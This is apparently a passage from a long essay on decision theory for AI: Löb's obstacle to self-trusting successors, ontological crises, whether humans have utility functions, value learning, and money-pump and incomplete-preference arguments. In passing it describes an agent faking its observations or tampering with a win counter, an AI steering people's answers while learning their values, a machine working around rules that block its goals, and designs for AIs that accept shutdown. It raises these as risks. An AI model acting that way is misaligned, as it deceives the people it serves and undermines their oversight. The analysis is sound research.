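The parent already relies on $T$ for its own proofs, but by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. The parent can therefore trust the child's proof that an action is safe only when it could prove the same thing itself. It can't check all the child's actions in advance, because the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will find actions the parent hasn't thought of. The parent should be able to trust the child without predicting exactly what it will do, a requirement Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle.

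To see why general trust is impossible, let $\varphi$ be "the moon is made of cheese" and suppose that $T$ does prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Any sufficiently powerful system also contains a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then the moon is made of cheese". The trouble then takes four steps:

1. If $T$ proved $L$, it could also prove that it had done so. Putting the two together, it would prove that the moon is made of cheese. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
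2. Since $T$ trusts its own proofs, it can go from $\Box\varphi$ to $\varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$.
3. That is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$ and can verify that it has.
4. From steps 2 and 3, $T$ proves that the moon is made of cheese.

The same reasoning works for any other sentence, so a system that trusts all its own proofs can prove everything, including that a dangerous action is safe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds a similar problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when they model agents that reason about themselves. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

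One way around the obstacle is to give the child a weaker system than the parent's. If we add to $T$ the axiom that $T$ is consistent, the new system can prove $T$'s consistency, which a consistent $T$ cannot. A parent with a hundred such axioms could have a child with ninety-nine, but none would be left after a hundred generations. Even an infinite stack of axioms would run out after finitely many generations, and each child would be able to prove less than its parent.

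Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline, but neither gives a plausible design for an agent's beliefs. In one, every system in an endless chain trusts the next, subject to a condition that it can check for each link but can't prove for all of them at once. The first system in the chain ends up believing that standard set theory is inconsistent. In the other, the systems refer to an unknown number $k$. When the child proves that an action is safe for $k$ steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for $k-1$. Mathematically, $k$ can be as large as we like, but it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number.

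Requiring proof would hold an agent back even without Löb's obstacle. Moser and colleagues point out that an agent will miss infinitely many real improvements to itself if it accepts only provable ones. To prove that a new program is an improvement, the agent may have to prove that its present program fails at some task. A program can fail by running forever, and no proof system can prove this for every program that never stops.

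Agents that work with probabilities may escape the obstacle, since Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski and colleagues used this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their most informative result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its response to each situation separately. It doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will use the same decision rule. Roughly, the agent gains nothing by forcing a particular response on its later self, because it expects its later self to do at least as well as the best response it could force.

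The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response and can't set off further modifications. The agent also has to estimate the value of its later choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It might be indifferent, like the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' model.

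The agent must also be able to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a red or a green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will probably press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and it may end up with 5 dollars when it could have had 10. This agent has a reason to change how it makes decisions but no reason to stop wanting money, so its decision rule may change even if its utility function stays fixed.

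Unlike the gradual decay that Tětek and colleagues describe, Löb's obstacle doesn't make an agent's values drift. An agent that insists on proof must either refuse to build a successor as capable as itself or build one without the proof it wanted. Whether realistic agents can do better is still open. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend to agents that lack the time to work out everything their beliefs imply.

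### When the picture of the world changes

A utility function scores outcomes as the agent describes them, so it can fail when that description turns out to be wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, since an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. His example is an agent that understands the world through classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer refers to anything definite.

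His worked example is a much simpler agent, which believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function covers only the four squares of the old model, so it has to work out which of the five, if any, is the one it wanted.

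De Blanc translates each new square into a probability distribution over the old ones. He also defines a translation in the other direction, and a computer search looks for the pair of translations that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors. It also matched the second new square with the second old one and the fourth new square with the third old one, and split the middle new square almost evenly between those two old squares. The agent therefore still values only the right end, as most people would expect.

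But suppose its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the third square is two steps from the left end, while the fourth is one step from the right. De Blanc's translation would give these utilities:

| Goal in the old corridor | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
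|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent would now head for the fourth square and regard the third as about half as good. Its original utility function doesn't imply this. Someone who cared about the distance from the left end would want the third square to have a utility of 1, and the original function fits both readings equally well because they gave the same utilities in the old corridor.

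The argument for goal preservation can't settle which translation the agent should use. The agent's current function can't score futures in the five-square corridor until the agent has translated it, and each translation will then rate itself highly. So the agent could want very much to keep its values and still not know what keeping them would involve.

Defining utility over the agent's observations would avoid the problem, because observations keep the same form whatever the agent learns about the world. De Blanc rejects this because such an agent might fake its observations, much as the chess robot could tamper with its win counter. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests defining utility by specifications that the agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. For example, "the square where the corridor ends on the right" would pick out the correct square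 in both corridors. This works only if the designers choose a description that still fits after the discovery. De Blanc hoped that designers could translate a utility function into every model the agent might adopt before they switched the agent on. He admits that his own method is ad hoc, and it works only for models with a small number of states.

People go through ontological crises too. The standard example, in LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of her goals no longer make sense. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (December 2012), Dai wrote that we have little idea how to translate our values into a new model of the world. As far as he could tell, people don't really try, but keep their old model and values and add a few heuristics for using the new physics when they need it. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms, for example,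 still buys apples as before and thinks about atoms only in a chemistry lesson.

This works well enough for apples. McCluskey complained in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers on the subject typically choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, and he described one he wouldn't know how to resolve. The resolution is also fairly obvious in the corridor example when the goal is the right end, but not when the goal is the third square.

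### What is left of the stability claim

Dai's claim about utility functions holds if nobody else reacts to the agent's code and the agent chooses perfectly, knows what each modification would do, and can apply its function to any model of the world it adopts. Nobody knows how to build such an agent. A more realistic one would still have good reason to refuse changes whose effects it can foresee and evaluate, as Gandhi does with the murder pill. But it might overlook a flaw that only matters much later, or find it useful to want revenge. And if it has to reinterpret its goals, its utility function may not determine how.

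This doesn't make heuristics any more stable. An agent guided by heuristics can also choose its successors carelessly, and its rivals may also treat it better if it visibly changes what it wants. Heuristics may have an advantage when the agent's picture of the world changes, because a rule about taking an umbrella when the sky is dark works whatever clouds turn out to be. But when no heuristic applies, the agent still has to work out what to value, and it would face the same problem of translation.

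## Human beings without utility functions, seen as a problem

From 2009, several LessWrong writers argued that people don't have utility functions. Many of them hoped that a future AI would act on human values, so they wanted to know what it was supposed to act on. Yudkowsky had already warned in *Fake Utility Functions* that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function, any more than to compress a large computer file down to ten bits. That still allowed for a very complicated function, but the later posts raised the worse possibility that people have no utility function at all.

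### How people choose between gambles

Much of the evidence came from psychology. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave Allais's ticket problem to 72 people, with the same figures but imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 82% took the sure 2,400, and in the second, 83% took the chance of winning 2,500. No utility function is consistent with both choices.

The finding has held up, though not under all conditions. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, some with weaker effects. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues (2022) examined 81 experiments on Allais's problem and judged the effect fragile. It appears more often when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and some designs tend to reverse it.

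Someone who chooses as Allais predicted could still have very stable values. Kahneman and Tversky's own theory gives every gamble a score, just not its expected utility, and a person might consult the same scores for life. Preference reversals are harder to fit into this picture. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar
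- a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars

The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They suspected, among other things, that the students hadn't bothered to think, so they paid some of their own subjects according to their decisions. Subjects who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without this payment and 70% of the time with it.

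A reversal can look like a circular preference. If a student prices the long shot at 5 dollars and the safer bet at 4, her prices imply that she prefers the long shot, but she chose the safer bet. *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a LessWrong post, constructs such cycles from several known biases. For example, people value a toaster more when a more expensive one is next to it, but most would deny that a toaster they won't buy makes any difference. Together, these judgments imply that they value the same toaster more than itself.

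Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this reading in 1990 and found that only about a tenth of reversals came from circular choices. The main cause was that people overprice long shots when asked to name a sum of money. So I think reversals are good evidence that the value someone puts on a bet depends on how one asks, but not good evidence of circular preferences. This dependence is just as much a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a utility function from a person's answers.

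Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. They might say they liked her smile, when the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

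### A robot that shoots at blue things

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought the problem came from assuming that there was a goal to find. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), he described a robot that moves forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. An observer would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. But if someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, it keeps shooting the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone fits it with a lens that makes yellow look blue, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

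Alexander suggested that people may be similar. A man runs out of a burning building but doesn't pay to have his body frozen in the hope of revival. One could argue that he secretly fears death, because he ran, or that he secretly doesn't, because he never signed up to be frozen. Alexander wrote in *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011) that both arguments assume an underlying utility function with a single term for death. He thought it more likely that fire triggers running, while thinking about old age doesn't trigger signing up to be frozen.

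Commenters pointed out that the man could just be afraid of burning. One also objected that Alexander's view, even if it predicts behaviour well, doesn't help anyone decide what utility function to give an AI. That is fair, but the view does imply that if fire and old age set off unrelated behaviours, we can't find out how much the man values his life by watching him run.

Dai replied to the robot post that people do plan, at least partly, and that this hardly makes things easier. If the robot planned using a utility function that penalised blue cells in a grid, it would still be unclear what the robot wants, because the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. This problem is called an ontological crisis. Another commenter thought the question mattered only for people, because we can ask them what they want, whereas the robot couldn't answer. If asked what he wanted under a strange new picture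 of the world, he would say that he didn't know and would like to defer to a smarter version of himself.

### Whose preferences?

Dai had stated the problem more sharply two years earlier, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). In his toy agent, the "master" stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious mind and controls everything the agent does. The master can't act, but it can give the slave pleasure and pain and rewrite its values. So the slave may love number theory for its own sake until one day it suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics. It never learns that the master made the change because politics now offered more status.

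Dai asked what a procedure for extracting preferences should return for this agent, and considered three answers:

- The master's values are the real ones, since the slave's are only a means to them. But perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and in the model only the slave is conscious.
- The slave's values are the real ones. But they keep changing, so the result would depend on the day of the extraction, and Dai thought this randomness "seems wrong".
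- The right answer is a compromise between the two. Dai attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson, and admitted that he didn't understand the reasons for it.

One commenter didn't see why randomness was a problem, since people often fall in love more or less by accident and don't love any less when they reflect on it. Another doubted the psychological explanation, because far more people work hard at mathematics than could gain status from it. He thought such obsessions were more likely side effects of a general tendency to pursue whatever a society encourages.

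The model is useful even if its psychology is wrong, because it separates three questions that are easy to confuse: which part of a person has the authority to decide, what goals to give a machine meant to serve her, and what she would become if she could edit her own mind. Dai returned to the third question in 2023. Answering one needn't answer the others. For example, even if the slave has the authority, its values might not survive if it could rewrite itself.

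Alexander argued elsewhere in his series that the unconscious has no preferences to bargain with. A dieter who craves a cookie would press a button to remove the craving, but a child who wants to be an astronaut would refuse to have that wish removed. A commenter objected that people who want heroin invent new ways to get it instead of only following habits, and Alexander conceded that his model was too simple.

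The writer Luke Muehlhauser hoped that neuroscience could settle the matter. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), he drew on research that finds three systems in the brain that assign value. A "model-based" system works out the consequences of an action, a "model-free" one repeats whatever has worked before, and a Pavlovian one produces mostly automatic reactions. Perhaps the model-based system contains a utility function, and the other two obscure it. Muehlhauser said that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses anything as coherent as a utility function. Even if it does, a brain scan can't show that its values should override the others. People might well endorse its judgments on reflection, but they would probably be using that same system to reflect.

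*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which Muehlhauser co-wrote, gives a practical reason to worry about inconsistency. A powerful machine built to satisfy people's desires can't satisfy contradictory ones, so it might find it easier to change the people. The paper recommends giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they want to have. For example, if Mary wants cake but also wants to stop wanting it, the machine might disregard her desire for cake. The paper lists open questions, including which method of extrapolation to use and whether different people's values would converge.

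In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), Alexander imagines Bob, who thinks that a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten this answer, Bob gives five years to a hedge fund manager who steals $1 million. One could write an equation that predicts Bob's sentences, perhaps with a term for how hungry he is. But Bob would be horrified to see it, and if he could, he would have brain surgery to remove the tendencies it describes. Alexander is therefore reluctant to call them preferences. He thinks the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency that survives when Bob weighs all his tendencies against each other, including his wish to be fair and consistent.

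Bob's equation is a clear case of reflective instability, but it is less clear what he would replace it with. He could keep the homeless man's ten years and give the manager twenty, or keep the manager's five and give the homeless man one. Both are consistent, and his choice may well depend on which case he considered first. A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test, which also requires Bob's judgements to agree with those of a copy of him who saw the cases in a different order. Nobody knows whether people's values would pass this test if people could rewrite themselves. If they wouldn't, the values a person ends up with depend on the order in which she makes her changes.

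### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

In the comments on *Secrets of the eliminati*, one reader wondered whether someone who watched enough games of Connect Four could work out that the aim was four in a row. Another suggested going through all possible goals, starting with the simplest, until one explained the moves. This works if the players are perfect, but it was unclear how to apply it to people, who make mistakes.

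Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper that we can't infer what people want from their behavior alone. Let $\pi$ be a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. To explain her policy, we need a reward function $R$ for what she wants and a planner $p$ for how she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. The explanation fits if $p(R)=\pi$.

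Suppose Mary eats cake most evenings and says each time that she wishes she hadn't. A sensible explanation is that she wants to be healthy and is bad at resisting cake. But at least three others fit equally well:

1. She wants to do exactly what she does, complaints included, and plans perfectly. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else.
2. She wants the exact opposite and plans as badly as possible. This reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner choose the worst action.
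3. She wants nothing at all. The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway.

More observation can't rule any of these out, because they agree about everything Mary would ever do. The obvious next step is to prefer the simplest explanation. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has $p$ and $R$ can compute $\pi$ by running one on the other, so for every explanation that fits,

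$$K(p,R)\;\ge\;K(\pi)-c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. But each of the three silly explanations needs only a program for $\pi$ and a few extra lines, so its length is at most $K(\pi)+c'$, for another small constant $c'$. They are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible one also has to state where Mary's wants end and her mistakes begin, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be considerably longer. That last step is an argument and not a theorem, but even without it, simplicity gives us no reason to reject the silly explanations.

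Armstrong accepts that people work out each other's wishes all the time, but says they can do it because they share assumptions, for instance that someone who looks ashamed has done something she didn't want to do. An AI could use the same assumptions, but somebody would have to supply them, since it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

Looking inside Mary's head might also help, since the three explanations describe very different mechanisms. The result as stated concerns only her behavior, so it would not apply to this approach. We would still need a theory to decide which parts of the mechanism count as wants. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post had already suggested comparing a person with every possible implementation of every utility function, including faulty ones, and noticed that this would require a theory of which faults are worse.

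In practice, fairly weak assumptions might be enough. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn simulated agents' biases along with their goals, assuming either that the agents were close to optimal or that some of their goals were known. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But it required a less exact method of planning, and the losses from that method outweighed the gains from learning the biases.

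### Building a utility function from parts

Armstrong concluded that if people have no utility function to discover, someone would have to make one. His 2019 research agenda proposed a way to do this. It starts from "partial preferences", which are comparisons a person makes in her own mental models, usually between two imagined situations that differ in only a few respects. For example, Mary makes one when she imagines this evening with and without cake, and another when she imagines being seventy in good health and in bad health.

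The method then has to fill in the comparisons she has never made. One way is to ask her hypothetical questions brief enough that answering them doesn't change her mind. Next, it puts her preferences on a common scale, weights them by how strongly she holds them, and adds them up. Her preferences about her own preferences change the weights. If cake tonight has a weight of 5 and her future health has a weight of 4, cake wins. If her wish not to want cake halves the weight on cake, health wins by 4 to 2.5.

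I made up these numbers, and the outcome depends on them. If her wish had cut the weight by only a tenth, cake would still have won, by 4.5 to 4. Mary may never have thought about how much her wish should count, in which case using the method means choosing an amount for her. The same difficulty arose with the system that played chess and checkers without any fixed rate of exchange between them, where writing down a ratio gave it a new value. Armstrong acknowledges this. He calls the process synthesis, expects that many different results would be acceptable, and aims for a function good enough to avoid disasters.

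He prefers this to letting people reflect for as long as they like, partly because a long series of reasonable-looking changes can lead people to values they would now find appalling. His method deals with that danger by stopping early. It gives a machine something definite to work with, but we still don't know whether Mary would adopt the function herself, or keep it if she did.

An AI that learns values by asking questions could also influence the answers through the wording and timing of its questions, as Armstrong had pointed out earlier in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with students suggest that this might be easy. The AI could make people appear to prefer long shots by asking them to price the bets, or safe bets by asking them to choose between them. Armstrong's solution is an agent that is indifferent to which values it learns, so that it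 gains nothing by steering the answers.

### Were utility functions ever meant for people?

Some participants in these discussions didn't see the lack of a utility function as a problem. Kaj Sotala argued in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010) that utility functions are a good tool for designing an AI, which should be predictable and have stable preferences, but a bad model of humans, who don't have these traits. He preferred decision field theory, in which a person's attention shifts between possible results until one option has built up enough support.

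Suppose a person must choose between two options that depend on a coin toss. Option A pays 200 on heads and loses 200 on tails, while option B loses 500 on heads and pays 500 on tails. Both are worth 0 on average. Each time she thinks about heads, A gains 700 over B, and each time she thinks about tails, B gains 700 over A. If she needs a lead of 1,400 before she decides, she will choose A as soon as she has thought about heads two more times than tails. On another day, she might choose B. This explains why she hesitates and why her choices vary. The payoffs in the model stay fixed, but Sotala thought that real people's values change too.

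Qiaochu Yuan went further in *Against utility functions* (2014) and proposed that people stop talking about utility functions in human ethics altogether. He noted that LessWrong's basic texts on the subject were meant to improve reasoning about AI. He worried about people who think they know their utility function and then say bizarre things about what it implies or, worse, act on those conclusions.

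In the comments, Yuan added that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem relies on assumptions that people constantly violate, such as that an agent makes a single plan for its whole life. Another commenter answered that planning as one goes is mathematically equivalent to choosing one big plan that covers every contingency. That is true, but the plan gets very large. Someone who faces ten decisions, and learns one of two possible pieces of news between each decision and the next, has to plan for 1,023 situations. Yuan replied that people don't do anything close to this.

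Another reply was that ideally rational choice is hard to define without utility functions. But the commenter agreed with Yuan about the danger, arguing that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, so people shouldn't act as if they had a utility function until they know how to find one that isn't wrong.

I think Yuan is right about everyday ethics. Mary can live a decent life without knowing how many slices of cake a year of good health is worth, and if she picked a number and stuck to it, she would probably live a worse one. Dai's worry is compatible with this, because it is about what happens once people can rewrite themselves or hand their values to something that can. Mary's muddle does little harm now partly because she can't do either.

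Some people also doubted that machines need utility functions. A commenter on Yuan's post suggested that AIs with utility functions may be more dangerous than some kinds without them. *Humans don't generally have utility functions* suggests building an AI from a large collection of ad hoc rules, since people work in a similar way and don't get stuck in their cycles. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* objects that rules conflict, and that a very capable machine would look for ways around any rule that blocked its goals. The second objection assumes that the machine has goals apart from its rules, but the proposed AI might not have any. *Humans don't generally have utility functions* also speculates that such an AI would find it easier to improve itself, but gives no reason to think that the improved version would keep the same rules.

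## Whether agents without a utility function must lose out

People manage without utility functions, so perhaps an AI could too. Omohundro thought instead that self-improvement turns systems into expected-utility maximisers, because he believed that only maximising expected utility could remove all of what he called vulnerabilities. These are situations in which a system uses up resources and gets nothing for them.

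Yudkowsky made a similar argument about dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He held that a family of theorems supports the conclusion that an agent must be defeating its own purposes somewhere if we can't describe it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. If it works, heuristics and subagents are only temporary carriers of value, because any capable agent that starts with them will end up with a utility function.

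### Circular preferences

Yudkowsky's easiest case is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She now has the pizza she started with and one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

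She could escape this pump by thinking ahead. Taking the onion pizza would lead to the mushroom one, which she likes less than pineapple, so she would stop at pineapple. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. In pizza terms, the diner starts with onion, and the waiter makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

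1. She can pay a penny to keep her onion pizza.
2. She can swap it for pineapple.
3. She can swap it for mushroom.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers mushroom to onion. The second offer is therefore a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. The first offer is then a choice between onion for a penny and pineapple for free, so she pays if she prefers onion by more than a penny. But she could have kept the onion pizza for nothing by refusing all three offers.

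One could defend her preferences, like the Allais chooser's, by redescribing the outcomes so that onion pizza at the start of the meal counts as a different outcome from onion pizza at the end. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes should count as different only when it is rational to care about the difference.

So the diner must either lose a penny or, at some point, act against what she wants at that moment. This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that she must have a utility function, because preferences without cycles can still have gaps.

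### An egg and a wedding album

Suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg, and someone offers her a long-lost wedding album. She has a preferential gap between the two, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that. Write $A$ for the egg, $A^-$ for the egg with a dollar less, and $B$ for the album. She prefers $A$ to $A^-$, but has a preferential gap between $B$ and each of them.

She knows in advance that she will face two choices. At node 1 she can keep $A$ or give it up and move on to node 2, where she can have either $B$ or $A^-$. Moving on looks acceptable because it could get her the album, which she doesn't consider worse than the egg. At node 2, $A^-$ looks acceptable too, since she doesn't prefer the album to it. If she moves on and then chooses $A^-$, she will have paid a dollar for an egg she already owned.

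But her preferences don't force her to do this. She could have stopped at node 1, or taken the album at node 2, without going against anything she wants. A swindler can't rely on her either, because, as Gustafsson points out, he may only end up trading the album for the egg. This result is much weaker than the one about pizza, and the coherence argument needs something stronger, because an agent with a gap in its preferences has no utility function.

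### A rule for avoiding the loss

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the so-called coherence theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's.

"Dutch book" arguments involve sure losses, but they concern beliefs. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain are each 60% likely would pay 60 cents for a one-dollar ticket on each, and lose 20 cents whatever the weather. She could fix this by changing her probabilities, without changing her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. Under this theorem, an agent avoids dominated policies if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences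 are complete and transitive. Thornley says that Omohundro's derivation goes wrong by ignoring completeness.

Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson also relies on it in his arguments for other axioms, including transitivity. There is no true money pump for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and still pay the same amount when the risk is 0.1% or one in a trillion. Bales (2023) observes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this may look foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

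For gaps, Thornley proposed the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. If the collector gives up the egg at node 1, the rule requires her to refuse $A^-$ at node 2 and take the album. She doesn't prefer $A^-$ to the album, so she gives up nothing she prefers by following the rule. Thornley claims that the rule blocks every possible money pump for completeness in this way.

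He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. His proof that the rule never conflicts with a preference goes roughly as follows. Suppose the agent turned down $X$ and must now choose between $Y$ and $Z$. The rule could conflict with its preferences only by forbidding the option it prefers. Say it prefers $Y$ to $Z$, but the rule forbids $Y$ because $Y$ is worse than $X$. By transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$. An agent that looks ahead would have known that both remaining options were worse than $X$, so it wouldn't have turned $X$ down.

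The proof fails if the agent can be surprised. If the collector gives up the egg and then learns that the album has burned, she can only buy the egg for a dollar or leave with nothing. Both are worse than the egg she turned down, so the rule forbids both. She should obviously pay the dollar, so the rule needs an exception for surprises. Thornley later became less confident that it is reasonable to assume agents know the trades in advance when predicting what advanced AIs will do.

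### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into formal results. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now. If there are several, it picks one that wasn't worse than another plan available at an earlier point. At node 2, both $A^-$ and the album are acceptable, but at node 1 the collector could have kept the egg, which was better than $A^-$, so she takes the album.

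The rule works for an agent that picks the best-looking plan and reconsiders at every step, and for one that reasons backwards from its final choice. It also covers chance events. For the first kind of agent, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, but the second kind doesn't need this assumption. An agent that sticks to its original plan is even safer. Petersen requires only that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

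Avoiding dominated strategies is a fairly weak requirement, though. In the discussion of Thornley's post, a commenter described an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but has a preferential gap between $A$ and $C$, so it might choose either. If the agent can also upgrade from $C$ to $B$ for a penny, and then from $B$ to $A$ for another, it foresees that choosing $C$ will leave it with $A$ and two pennies less, so it would pay one penny to have $A$ straight away. In effect, it pays to avoid being given more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the strategy isn't dominated.

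Another worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule might gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences and end up behaving as if it had a utility function. Petersen calls this trammelling. He thinks it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead, and illustrates this with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it now prefers hay.

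John Wentworth, who studies theories of agency, replied that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if its preferences were complete. That would be a problem for Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to make AIs accept being shut down. Wentworth and David Lorell had already argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because an agent's parts could gain by making agreements in advance.

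Petersen answered that the gaps show up again when the agent faces the same options a second time. An agent offered the egg, the egg with an extra dollar, or the album might take the album today and the egg with the dollar tomorrow. If the album and the egg with the dollar had equal utility, the agent would always choose the album over the plain egg, but it sometimes doesn't.

Some trammelling can happen when unexpected options appear, but Petersen proved that it is limited. Suppose the options fall into three groups, such as eggs, albums and letters, each paired with various sums of money. The agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. However many unexpected options appear, there will be at least three options, one from each group, among which the agent can still choose freely.

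Petersen's limit applies only if comparability is transitive, which is a strong assumption. A collector who can't choose between the egg and the album might happily trade the album for the egg and a million dollars. She can then compare the egg plus a million dollars with both the album and the egg alone, but she still can't compare the album with the egg alone. Many gaps in people's preferences are probably like this, so we can't use Petersen's limit to predict how much of them would survive a long series of surprises.

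### Does it matter what one turned down?

Thornley's rule makes choices depend on history. If the collector has turned down the egg, she must take the album over $A^-$. If she never had the chance of the egg, she may take either. Gustafsson thinks this is hard to justify. Once the collector reaches node 2, she can't have the egg back for free, so he regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. In his view, the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get.

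Given this assumption, he can build a money pump that forces the loss. It has four steps, and the collector starts with the egg. She again knows all the offers in advance, and accepting one ends the series:

1. She can pay one dollar to keep the egg.
2. She can pay two dollars to keep the egg.
3. She can swap the egg for the album.
4. She can swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar.

At step 4 she might accept or refuse, since she has a gap between the two results. Refusing at step 3 therefore risks leaving her with the album and a dollar less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept the album at step 3. At step 2, she is then choosing between the egg for two dollars and the album, and again she might do either. Refusing at step 1 therefore risks costing her two dollars for the egg. The only other result is the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg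 for one dollar. So she pays the dollar, although refusing every offer would have left her with the egg for free.

Thornley's rule stops this at the last step. If the collector has turned down the album, she won't accept the album with a dollar less, so she can safely refuse at step 3. She then has no reason to pay at step 1 or 2, and ends up with either the egg or the album without paying anything. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required an agent to stick to her plan unless she preferred to abandon it, but he denies that it does. He would say that the collector can take the worse album deal at step 4 without being irrational at that moment.

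He may be right about that, but it wouldn't show what an AI will do. The collector can avoid the loss by following the rule, whether or not reason requires her to. Before the first offer, she can see that following it will save her a dollar and never conflict with her preferences, so she has good reason to become someone who follows it. An AI that could edit its own code could presumably build the rule in, and then wouldn't need to fill the gap. The diner with circular preferences, by contrast, would sometimes have to refuse a pizza she wanted more than the one she had.

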